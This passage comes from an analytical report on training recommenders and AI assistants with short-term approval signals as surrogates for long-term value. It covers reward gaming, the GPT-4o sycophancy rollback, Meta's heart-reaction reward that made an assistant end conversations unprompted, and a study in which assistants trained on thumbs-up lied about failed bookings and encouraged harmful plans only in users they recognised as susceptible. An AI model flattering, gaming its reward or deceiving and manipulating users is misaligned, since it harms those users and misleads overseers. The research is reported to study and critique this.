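These randomised results are better evidence than the correlations that led to the rewards, but they don't establish the five-month effect, because the first experiment used another proxy for long-term visits. In the second, the recommender was rewarded partly for increasing visits, so the rise in satisfying views is more informative than the rise in visits. A recommender could have brought people back to the home page without showing them anything they liked.

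### Why validation on past experiments does not carry over

All three companies learned what predicts long-term value from data that earlier versions of their products had produced. A learner may raise the same surrogate in a way that was rare in those data. In an invented example, a product has a quality *q*, which helps users, and a gameable feature *g*, which raises the surrogate but harms users:

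surrogate = *q* + *g*

long-term outcome = *q* − 0.5*g*

Suppose that past changes to the product moved *q* and *g* independently, with a variance of 1 in *q* and 0.04 in *g*. The correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is then

(1 − 0.5 × 0.04) / √(1.04 × 1.01) = 0.96.

If the changes follow a normal distribution, the surrogate and the outcome moved in the same direction about 90% of the time. A regression on these changes would predict an outcome gain of 0.98/1.04 = 0.94 for each one-unit gain in the surrogate. This is an excellent surrogate by any of the standards in the earlier sections.

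Now a learner trains on it. Raising *g* is much easier than improving quality, *q*, so the learner raises *q* by 0.2 and *g* by 2.

| | Calculation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | 0.2 + 2 | +2.2 |
| Predicted outcome | 0.94 × 2.2 | +2.1 |
| Actual outcome | 0.2 − 0.5 × 2 | −0.8 |

In past changes, *g* had a standard deviation of only 0.2, so the learner has moved it ten standard deviations. The correlation of 0.96 was correct for those past changes, which consisted almost entirely of quality, and more experiments of the same kind would give about the same correlation. Sigerson and colleagues mention a Netflix method that tests decision rules on past experiments that weren't used to fit them. This guards against overfitting, but the held-out experiments contain as little *g* as the rest.

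The earlier example of notifications sent every seven days to raise day-7 activity fits this pattern. Past changes probably raised day-7 activity because people liked them, while a notification raises it whether or not people like the product more. Later notifications arrive on days 56 and 63, so they may not raise activity on day 60. They could also annoy people, as Facebook's year-long notification test suggests.

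The team in that example chose its schedule deliberately. A system trained to choose when to send notifications, with day-7 activity as its reward, could find the same schedule without anyone intending it. For an assistant trained on approval, *g* could be flattery.

#### Gaming and luck

A long-term result can be disappointing even if the learner hasn't gamed its target. Suppose a team tests 100 versions that have no effect, and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The version with the highest estimate will appear to gain about 2.5 by chance. If the team tests that version again on new users, the gain will probably disappear.

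The gamed version in the example would pass the second test because the 2.2 rise in its surrogate is real and would appear with any number of users. Larger or repeated tests protect against luck, but only data on the outcome can reveal gaming.

The reversal comes from a learner that alters the mix of changes, not from choosing the best of many ordinary ones. If a team picks a change from the same mix as before, and its true effect on the surrogate is +3, its expected effect on the outcome is +2.8.

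### How well the defences work

#### Using several surrogates

Combining several surrogates in the reward can make gaming harder, but an added surrogate helps only if it is hard to raise without improving quality. In the example, suppose the learner moves each feature in proportion to its weight in the reward. If the company averages the original surrogate with a second one that rises with *q* but not with *g*, the weight on *g* falls to 0.5. The learner then raises *g* by 1 instead of 2, and the loss shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3. But if the second surrogate has its own gameable feature that is equally easy to raise and equally harmful, the learner raises each gameable feature by 1 and the loss is again 0.8.

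Mixtures like the one Zito and colleagues tested at Google have worked well for evaluating launches, but serving as a training target is harder.

A company that can measure *g* directly could learn to penalise it, but past experiments provide little evidence of the harm because *g* barely varied in them. If the estimated long-term effect in each experiment has a standard error of 1, the company would need nearly 800 past experiments to detect the harm reliably. If it deliberately ran experiments with ten times as much variation in *g*, it would need only about eight. However, someone would first have to suspect that *g* is harmful, and some users would have to receive a version that may harm them.

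#### Limiting departures from past behaviour

Tencent, the Chinese internet company, built such a limit into its short-video recommender. *Multi-Task Fusion via Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term User Satisfaction in Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that learns how much weight to give predicted likes, shares, viewing time and other reactions when ranking videos. One part of the system generates sets of weights similar to those in past records, and another adjusts them within a fixed bound. The system then uses the set with the highest estimated reward.

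In live use, time spent in the app rose by 2.55% and the rate of positive interactions by 9.65%. These gains show that a constrained learner can still improve on the previous system, but they don't isolate the effect of the constraint. They are also little evidence of long-term benefit, because the learner maximises reward within a single session. That reward counts viewing time and interactions, with weights the team set by studying how each reaction relates to later time in the app.

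Zhang and colleagues at Tencent introduced the limit because a model often overestimates the value of choices that are absent from its data, and staying close to past choices reduces this error. Gaming is a different problem. In the invented example, training on the surrogate harms users even when the learner's estimate of it is perfectly accurate.

A limit would still reduce the damage in that example. If the company limited the change in *g* to two of its past standard deviations, *g* could rise by at most 0.4. With the same 0.2 gain in quality, the outcome would be unchanged instead of falling by 0.8. But the limit has to be measured from a fixed starting point. If the company measures each change from the latest version, five rounds of 0.4 bring *g* to 2. This could happen in a system like Tencent's, where new records replace old ones in the training data. A strict limit also rules out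 unfamiliar changes that would have been improvements.

#### Refitting the surrogate

Periodic refitting, which Google's team already does, works well when the link between surrogate and outcome changes slowly. It is less effective against gaming, partly because the company has to wait for the long-term outcomes of the gamed version before refitting.

Refitting can also miss the problem completely. Suppose the company launches the gamed version to everyone, and *g* stays at its new level. Later experiments again change *q* a lot and *g* only a little, so the correlation between the surrogate and the outcome is still 0.96. The refitted surrogate looks as good as before, even though every user is worse off. To discover the harm, the company has to compare users with the high level of *g* to users without it.

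#### Keeping a holdout from all launches together

A holdout group that receives none of the launches provides that comparison. Sigerson and colleagues list holdouts for a whole team or product among the long experiments that can validate a surrogate, but they don't cover methods for estimating the combined effect of many launches. They also note drawbacks, including maintaining the old version and withholding improvements from some users.

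A combined holdout is efficient because small effects add up. Suppose a recommender's surrogate predicts that each of 40 launches will raise retention by 0.1%, or 4% in total. The number of users needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size, so detecting the total effect takes 1/1,600 as many users as detecting one launch's effect. But good launches can hide a bad one. If 39 launches each add 0.1% and one subtracts 2%, retention still rises by 1.9%, and the holdout doesn't identify the bad launch.

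A total of 1.9% instead of 4% could also be due to luck, since companies launch the versions that looked best in testing. The company can check this by comparing the surrogate, as well as retention, in the two groups. If the surrogate rose by as much as expected from the original tests, luck in those tests can't explain the shortfall in retention, and the link between surrogate and outcome must have changed.

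The comparison can still miss harm that reaches both groups. If podcasters respond to Spotify's ranking by splitting their episodes, listeners in the holdout get the split episodes too.

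## ChatGPT and Meta's assistant: training on thumbs-up and love reactions

Companies can also train AI assistants on a surrogate by rewarding them for answers that people like. Signals such as a thumbs-up arrive within seconds. Spotify can correct its early estimate of a podcast after 60 days, when it has the actual listening figure. An assistant's maker has no such figure unless it later asks users how the advice turned out.

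### How a model of approval trains an assistant

A language model first learns to predict text and then to imitate good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and choose one. The company uses these choices to train a second model, called a preference model or reward model, which gives every answer a score. In the standard formula,

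Pr(people prefer answer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

An answer that scores one point higher should therefore win 73% of comparisons. The assistant then writes answers to new requests, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Companies usually add a penalty for differing too much from the original model, much like Tencent's limit on its video recommender.

Ordinary users react to one answer at a time, so a reward model trained on their reactions predicts the chance that an answer gets a positive reaction, such as a thumbs-up. The model isn't a surrogate index, because its training data doesn't record whether the advice worked or whether the user still thought well of it later.

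### Preference data that reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for flattery in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Crowdworkers had picked the more helpful answer in each pair. GPT-4 compared the two answers on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and the researchers then used these features in a regression to predict people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. But people also preferred truthful answers, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

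The researchers then tested the preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction came with an explanation, the model usually scored the correction higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. The test was demanding because the researchers had selected each agreeing answer from 4,096 attempts.

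Optimizing for such scores had mixed effects. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of up to 32 answers, the assistant was less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more often and tailored its feedback more to what they wanted to hear. Claude 2 already showed some flattery before this stage, so earlier training must have contributed.

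Agreement with the user is often justified, and Sharma and colleagues' regression did not separate justified agreement from unjustified agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, separated the two by using a language model to judge both the user's claim and the answer. The model's judgments matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one minus how often it was the less agreeable one.

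| User's claim | Crowdworkers (HH-RLHF) | Public voters (Chatbot Arena) | Annotators in five countries (Community Alignment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and concentrated where agreement is often appropriate. That fairly summarizes the first and third datasets, but in Chatbot Arena the largest gap in their breakdown is for invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The gap there also rises from 7.8 to 16.3 points when the stakes are high. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, which makes them the most similar of the three groups to users who click thumbs-up.

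Even a weak preference for agreement can have a strong effect. As with the gameable feature in the previous section, a learner can raise agreement far beyond the range found in the answers people compared.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what happened. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous". The second and longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came to be released.

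The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI normally tests many small adjustments separately before combining them into one model, and each of these had looked beneficial on its own. The combined model then went through the usual checks.

| Check before launch | Result |
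|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| A/B test on a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt the behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for flattery | Not yet part of the launch process |

OpenAI had to choose between the metrics and its testers' impressions. It launched because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

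In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) cite four employees who said that users in the A/B test preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT each day. OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but according to three employees cited in the article, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

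The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had trained the model to earn better ratings, so better ratings in the test showed that the training had worked, but not whether ratings rose because the answers were better. YouTube's use of predicted satisfaction as both reward and measure of success has the same weakness.

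It is less obvious why the testers liked a version that others complained about within two days. The complaints may have come from a vocal minority while most people were content. Or people may enjoy praise at first but tire of it after many answers, which would fit OpenAI's admission that it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In that case, the long-run effect would resemble the ad blindness that Google measured, and a short test would miss it.

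#### What OpenAI claimed about the cause

OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the thumbs-up reward and the other changes may each have contributed to the flattery, and that together they weakened the main reward, which had been holding flattery in check. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

An invented example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the main reward scores an honest critique of a weak business plan 0.20 points higher than empty praise, and two new rewards each score the praise 0.12 points higher. If only one new reward is added, the critique still scores 0.08 points higher overall, but if both are added, the praise scores 0.04 points higher. Testing each addition separately would not reveal this problem.

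Neither of OpenAI's accounts gives the weight of the new reward or the size of the gains in the A/B test. They also don't compare the update with the same update trained without the thumbs-up reward, which would be the most direct evidence of that reward's effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries state more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to too much weight on exchanges that users had liked, but they don't describe how the teams established this.

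User approval had probably shaped GPT-4o even before the update. OpenAI's first account describes thumbs-up as a regular part of its training. *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article, reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT collected millions of times a day. Versions trained heavily on such signals appealed to people but did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries these included the version that OpenAI restored in April. An A/B test against the previous version measures only the effect of the latest update, so it can miss flattery that has built up over several.

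#### The promised changes

In its first account, OpenAI promised to revise how it uses feedback and "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to give users more control over ChatGPT's personality. The second account has a longer list of changes, which doesn't repeat the promise about long-term satisfaction:

- OpenAI would block a launch over problems of behaviour, even if the A/B results looked good.
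- It would add tests for flattery to the launch process and improve its other offline tests and A/B tests.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing and let some volunteers try new versions early.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

These changes make it more likely that someone will notice flattery before a launch, but they don't measure whether users later endorse the help they got.

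### Meta's love reactions

Meta has published far more detail about a similar reward. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message by pressing and holding it. Only about 0.1% of messages get one. The team chose this signal because there were still enough hearts to learn from, their meaning was clear, and they correlated with users coming back.

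The researchers measured that correlation among new users. They counted users as retained if they were active between 8 and 14 days after their first day, and adjusted for the number of requests they made on the first day and how often they generated images. A first-day share of hearts ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of being retained. The same difference in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds.

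This is weak support for a training target. The correlation is adjusted for how much people used the assistant on day one, but not for how much they enjoy chatting to it, which could lead them both to give hearts and to return. The predicted effect of any realistic increase in hearts is also tiny. Suppose that 30% of new users return, that the share of hearts means the share of messages with a heart, and that the whole correlation is causal. Raising hearts from 0.100% to 0.128% of messages would then increase the share of new users who return by less than 0.005 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1.6 billion users of each version.

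#### The reward model and the live test

Meta trained a reward model to predict hearts from a million messages, each with up to ten preceding turns of conversation. Hearts are so rare that the team raised their share of the training examples to 10%. The reward model scored ten earlier versions of the assistant, and its average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts those versions produced in A/B tests. Han and colleagues take this as a reason to use the model when deciding which versions to release. But the result supports only a link between the score and the number of hearts, among versions that had not been trained to earn them.

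The team then trained three versions of the assistant. Training gave a weight of 0.7 to a helpfulness model based on expert annotators' choices, 0.3 to a safety model, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 to hearts, depending on the version. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, each of which answered at least a million requests.

| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
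| Hearts per 100,000 messages | about 100 | about 110 | about 128 |
| Helpfulness score (offline) | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations (offline test) | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise in hearts at the higher weight is convincing. The rise of nearly 10% at the lower weight is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from under 1% to about 19%. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats requests as independent even though one user may have sent many.

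The answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but not longer. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the higher weight also began to end conversations for no reason, and it answered one user's gibberish with repeated goodbyes. People often give a heart as they leave, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. The reward model learned this association, so training the assistant to score well on it led the assistant to produce farewells.

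Han and colleagues report no visible gaming at the lower weight, yet more than half of the increase in "bye" had already occurred at that weight, and that version answered one user's greeting with "It was nice chatting with you". The farewells also explain little of the 28% gain. If messages with "bye" get hearts at twice the usual rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% adds only about 2% to total hearts.

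More importantly, the rest may not reflect better help. The reward model was poor at telling true statements from false ones, and it sometimes penalised justified refusals. The researchers thought it was probably useful only for tone and style, and they report no test of unwarranted agreement.

### Which assumption failed

Whether ChatGPT's surrogates failed depends on which long-term outcome OpenAI cared about. If it cared only about daily use, the published facts don't show that they failed. Testers rated the update well and returned more often, and OpenAI withdrew it before anyone could see whether that would last.

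If the outcome is whether users later endorse the answers, surrogacy probably failed, as in the invented business plan example, because some of the update's thumbs-up seem to have come from unwarranted praise. This is an inference from how the answers changed, since OpenAI has not published users' later judgments of the two versions.

Return visits also rose, so measuring them would not have exposed the problem. Asking users randomly assigned to each version for a later verdict could have exposed it, but a direct test for flattery would have been quicker. Sharma and colleagues had already published one in 2023, in which an assistant comments on the same text with and without being told that the user wrote it. A company could also submit plans with known flaws to both versions. If the old version praised 20% of them and the new one 40%, about 80 plans per version would usually be enough to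 detect the change. Such a test doesn't measure how many users will regret following the praise, but it does show that the thumbs-up are now coming from a different kind of answer.

Meta relied on hearts to predict whether users would return, and both assumptions behind that prediction, comparability and surrogacy, are doubtful. Comparability is doubtful because the link between hearts and return was observed among users of an ordinary assistant, who often gave a heart when they had finished. A heart for a cheerful message that ends the conversation early may be a weaker sign that someone will come back. Surrogacy is doubtful because the training also changed helpfulness and the number of follow-up questions, either of which could affect return without changing hearts.

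Han and colleagues favour the simpler of two explanations for the drop in helpfulness, which is that adding hearts as a goal reduced the emphasis on helpfulness in training. Giving hearts a weight of 0.3 cut helpfulness from 70% of the total weight to 54%. The drop could also be a surrogate paradox, because hearts and helpfulness were generally positively correlated, yet training on hearts raised hearts but lowered helpfulness. To separate the two explanations, Meta could give the same weight to an unrelated goal and check whether helpfulness falls as much.

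Meta could also have measured directly whether users returned, because it had already assigned them at random to different versions. The paper reports only love reactions from the live test. If 30% of new users normally return in the second week, about 33,000 new users of each version would be enough to detect a fall of one percentage point. This comparison would test the outcome Meta used to justify the signal, though not whether users endorsed the help.

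### Learning which users are easy to influence

An average across all users can also hide harm to a few, as with the personalised learner. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, show how training on thumbs-up alone could lead an assistant to harm a few users in this way. They started with a small version of Meta's Llama 3 that had already been through safety training, and used other language models to simulate the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the assistant on the simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down.

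When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the assistant learned it within a few rounds. In a booking task, users gave poor ratings if the assistant admitted that a booking had failed, so it learned to claim success. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful plans when users wanted approval for them.

The researchers then made only some of the therapy users easy to influence, while the rest gave better ratings for responsible advice. Even when just 2% were easy to influence, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. That information described them as gullible or overdependent, which made them easy to spot, but the effect also appeared with less obvious cues.

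A company would have trouble noticing this. If 2% of users are susceptible and the assistant misbehaves with all of them and nobody else, 98% of randomly chosen conversations look normal. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the original assistant and the one trained with 2% susceptible users, presumably because the test questions lacked the cues that identify those users.

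Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety examples, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data, did not remove the behaviour in the therapy conversations, although it improved scores on standard tests. Using another model to discard harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, it stopped the assistant from lying about bookings, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking instead.

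These results show what a training method can produce, but they don't measure how often it happens in real products. Williams and colleagues tested only simulated users, who were more extreme than most people. Meta's live results are consistent with part of the mechanism, because hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But those categories describe topics rather than types of user, and Meta did not report whether any of these users came to harm. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, but this doesn't show that the model had learned to single them out.

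An assistant can also treat users differently without being trained on their reactions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. Putting a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. Including earlier conversation also raised the rate, even when that conversation came from a different person. This gives some support to OpenAI's remark that memory can sometimes make flattery worse.

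### What companies have disclosed since

OpenAI says that GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*. In October 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-6 for users of ChatGPT's free and cheapest plans to make answers shorter and less flattering, according to Tom’s Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?*. Earlier that month, Arizona's attorney general sued the company, alleging that it concealed features that make ChatGPT flattering in order to keep people using it. The figure and the update concern ChatGPT's answers and don't show how much thumbs-up and similar signals now count in training.

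OpenAI trained a "nerdy" personality for ChatGPT with a reward that unintentionally favoured mentions of goblins and gremlins. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that this personality produced 2.5% of answers but two-thirds of the goblin mentions, and that the habit spread to other parts of the model. The reward was for style rather than user approval, but the case shows that a habit can spread beyond the setting in which a company rewarded it. A cheerful tone learned from companionship chats could likewise appear in answers about loans or medical symptoms.

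The commercial goal still favours use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the older GPT-4o in February 2026, about 0.1% of users still chose it every day, and many protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Fortune, 2026). A retention metric would count these users' attachment as a success, whether GPT-4o had helped them or only pleased them.

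Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that companies should offer at least one optional assistant mode that aims at long-term well-being. That mode's reward would include delayed outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a person's goals. They acknowledge that this is difficult mainly because such outcomes are sparse, noisy and hard to trace to any one answer, while approval is plentiful. Companies also rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it, because that requires following up with the user.

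## Experiments with flattering assistants: approval now and effects later

OpenAI released its flattering update to GPT-4o together with several other changes, so the episode can't show what flattery by itself does to users. Randomised experiments can isolate that effect. Researchers give some people an assistant that agrees with them and other people one that doesn't, then compare the groups on approval and on a later outcome that matters. Most of these experiments measure the later outcome within minutes, and the longest measures it after three weeks.

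### How often ordinary assistants take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often existing models flatter users in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, requests for personal advice and counted the replies that clearly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. They found that the models did this "49% more often than humans".

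The paper's charts suggest that the models endorsed users about 87% of the time on advice questions, more than twice the human rate of 39%. The charts label each model with its difference from the human rate, and the average difference on advice questions is 48. On a second set of questions, the human rate is 0% and the average difference is 51, which must mean percentage points because a 51% increase from zero would still be zero. If the first chart uses the same units, the models' rate on advice questions is 39% plus 48 points. If 48 instead meant a 48% increase, the rate would be about 58%.

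The 87% covers only replies that took a clear position, which the typical model did on 885 of 3,027 advice questions. But Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also counted the unclear replies in other ways, and they report in their preprint of the same title that models still endorsed users far more often than people did.

The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The researchers chose only posts for which the community had answered yes, so the human rate of siding with the poster is zero. The models' rate was 51%. One poster had left bags of rubbish on a tree branch because a park had no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable.

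### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being the poster in one of four Reddit disputes where the community had blamed the poster. They read one reply, which either backed the poster or agreed with the community. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the person's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

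Right afterwards, participants answered questions on seven-point scales. The measure of willingness to make amends combines apologising, doing something to improve the situation and changing one's own behaviour. The table shows the effect of the flattering reply compared with the critical one. All the effects are statistically significant.

| | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated source varied (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
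|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Trust in the adviser's competence and integrity also rose. Approval and willingness to make amends moved in opposite directions in all three experiments, so a team choosing by ratings in an A/B test would have picked the flattering version each time. Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. In these messages, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although the other person was imaginary.

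Telling participants that the reply came from an AI rather than a person lowered their ratings of it but did not detectably weaken its influence. Participants also did not recognise the flattery. After the live chat, about as many described the flattering assistant as objective or unbiased (7%) as the critical one (8%), according to the preprint.

#### The missing neutral assistant

These experiments compare an assistant that always takes the user's side with one that always finds fault. The difference in their effects could come from flattery, criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that participants often took neutral replies as agreement.

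The gap is hardest to interpret in the live chat, although it is the most realistic of the three. The researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody judged who had been at fault. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the critical assistant told such people they hadn't. If the flattering assistant left people like them less willing to apologise, that is not obviously a harm.

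Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with Cheng's, did include a neutral assistant in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. GPT-4o wrote an ordinary reply, and a second step removed any validating language. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the flattering assistant did not lead people to blame the other person more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than discussing it with the neutral one.

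The two sets of results can both be correct, because blaming someone else is a different measure from thinking oneself right. But the comparison makes it more likely that some of the effect in the table comes from the critical replies. A company that replaced a flattering assistant with a neutral one would probably see a smaller change than Cheng found.

### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran the longest of these experiments. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a flattering, neutral or challenging assistant, or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations over three weeks about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose topics where the person had done or was considering something that might be unwise, because empty agreement could do damage there.

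People rated the flattering assistant clearly higher than the neutral one. They felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on the advice. The feeling of being understood also grew over the three weeks, even though the assistant remembered nothing from earlier conversations. Effects on the rest of people's lives were small or undetectable. The table gives differences between the flattering and neutral groups in standard deviations.

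| Outcome | Effect of flattery | Statistically significant? | Main outcome named in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the assistant rather than close friends and family | +0.19 | yes | yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | no | yes |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | no | yes |
| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | no | yes |
| Satisfaction with social contact | −0.20 | yes | no |
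| Time spent with others | −0.03 | no | no |

Only one of the four main outcomes changed, the preference for asking the assistant, and that is closer to approval than to harm. The evidence of harm is lower satisfaction with social contact, which averaged 5.51 on a seven-point scale in the flattered group and 5.70 in the neutral group. If the answers are roughly normally distributed, a random person from the neutral group would report more satisfaction than one from the flattered group about 56% of the time. The researchers had planned to examine this outcome but had labelled it exploratory. The comparison with the neutral assistant also doesn't show whether flattery lowered satisfaction or neutral conversations raised it.

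Ibrahim and colleagues think that effortless understanding from an assistant makes friends and family seem worse by comparison. In the neutral group, people felt 0.56 points more understood by other humans than by the assistant. In the flattered group the gap was 0.13 points, and in a statistical analysis this narrowing accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers randomised only the assistant, not how understood people felt. Someone having trouble with friends might report both a narrower gap and less satisfaction. A surrogate learned from viewing records has the same confounding problem.

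The "effortful" in the paper's title comes from a separate experiment with 592 people. After one conversation with the flattering assistant, they expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the matter through. The experiment measured only expectations, so it doesn't show how their next conversation with a friend, relative or partner went.

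Users' emotional well-being did not differ between the three assistants. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this consistent with other studies of similar length, including OpenAI and MIT's four-week trial of chatbot use (2025). Three or four weeks may be too short for an effect to appear. Pandora's listeners took more than a year to respond fully to extra advertisements, and people probably change their friendships more slowly than their listening habits.

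### When ratings and results part company

Researchers can't check relationship advice against a correct answer, but two other experiments used tasks whose results they could score. In both, the ratings were poor predictors of the scores, though in different ways.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of one OpenAI model. One was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was the ordinary model, and two were told to flatter, either mildly or strongly. They first tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer. The accuracy-first version ended up right 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60%, the mild flatterer 45% and the strong flatterer 9%.

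Two hundred people then talked with one of the versions about three policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard. On five-point scales, participants gave the accurate version 3.66 for respect and the strongly flattering version 4.47. They rated their satisfaction at 3.76 with the accurate version and 4.41 with the ordinary one. Neither flattering version scored significantly higher than the ordinary one on respect, satisfaction or trust.

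The ordinary model already agreed with users' stated views on 72% to 80% of test questions, compared with 50% by chance. Making it less agreeable lowered approval, while making it more agreeable raised approval little or not at all. A company guided by ratings might therefore have trouble removing flattery even if it had no reason to add more. With only about 50 people per version, though, the study could have missed a modest gain like the one OpenAI's much larger A/B test may have picked up.

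The accurate version's low ratings may also be partly due to its bluntness, since it was instructed to push back directly and skip unnecessary praise. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their experiment can't separate participants' dislike of bluntness from their dislike of disagreement.

For the scored task, a different group of 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about a wrong delivery and one about noisy neighbours. They revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback. Another language model graded the drafts on a five-point scale. Emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, with no detectable difference in final quality between versions of the assistant. Because one group rated the assistants and another wrote the emails, the study doesn't show that the same people liked one version's feedback more and wrote no better with it.

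The experiment is also weak evidence that flattery does no harm to writing. All four versions of the assistant received the same extra instructions to help participants improve their drafts, for instance by identifying problems with clarity, grammar and tone, and this may have removed much of the flattery. Nearly two-thirds of participants rated their English as advanced, which left less to correct. The uncertainty is also large compared with the benefit of feedback. Relative to the ordinary version, mild flattery could have made the final score anything from 0.12 points lower to 0.20 points higher.

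#### Worse results with the same ratings

Flattery did much more damage in a harder task. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates with basic knowledge of machine learning to fix two programs that train prediction models. Each program contained four planted errors, and students had 10 to 15 minutes per program. Every student used a flattering chatbot for one program and a more corrective one for the other, in varying order. The flattering chatbot agreed with whatever the student thought was wrong with the program.

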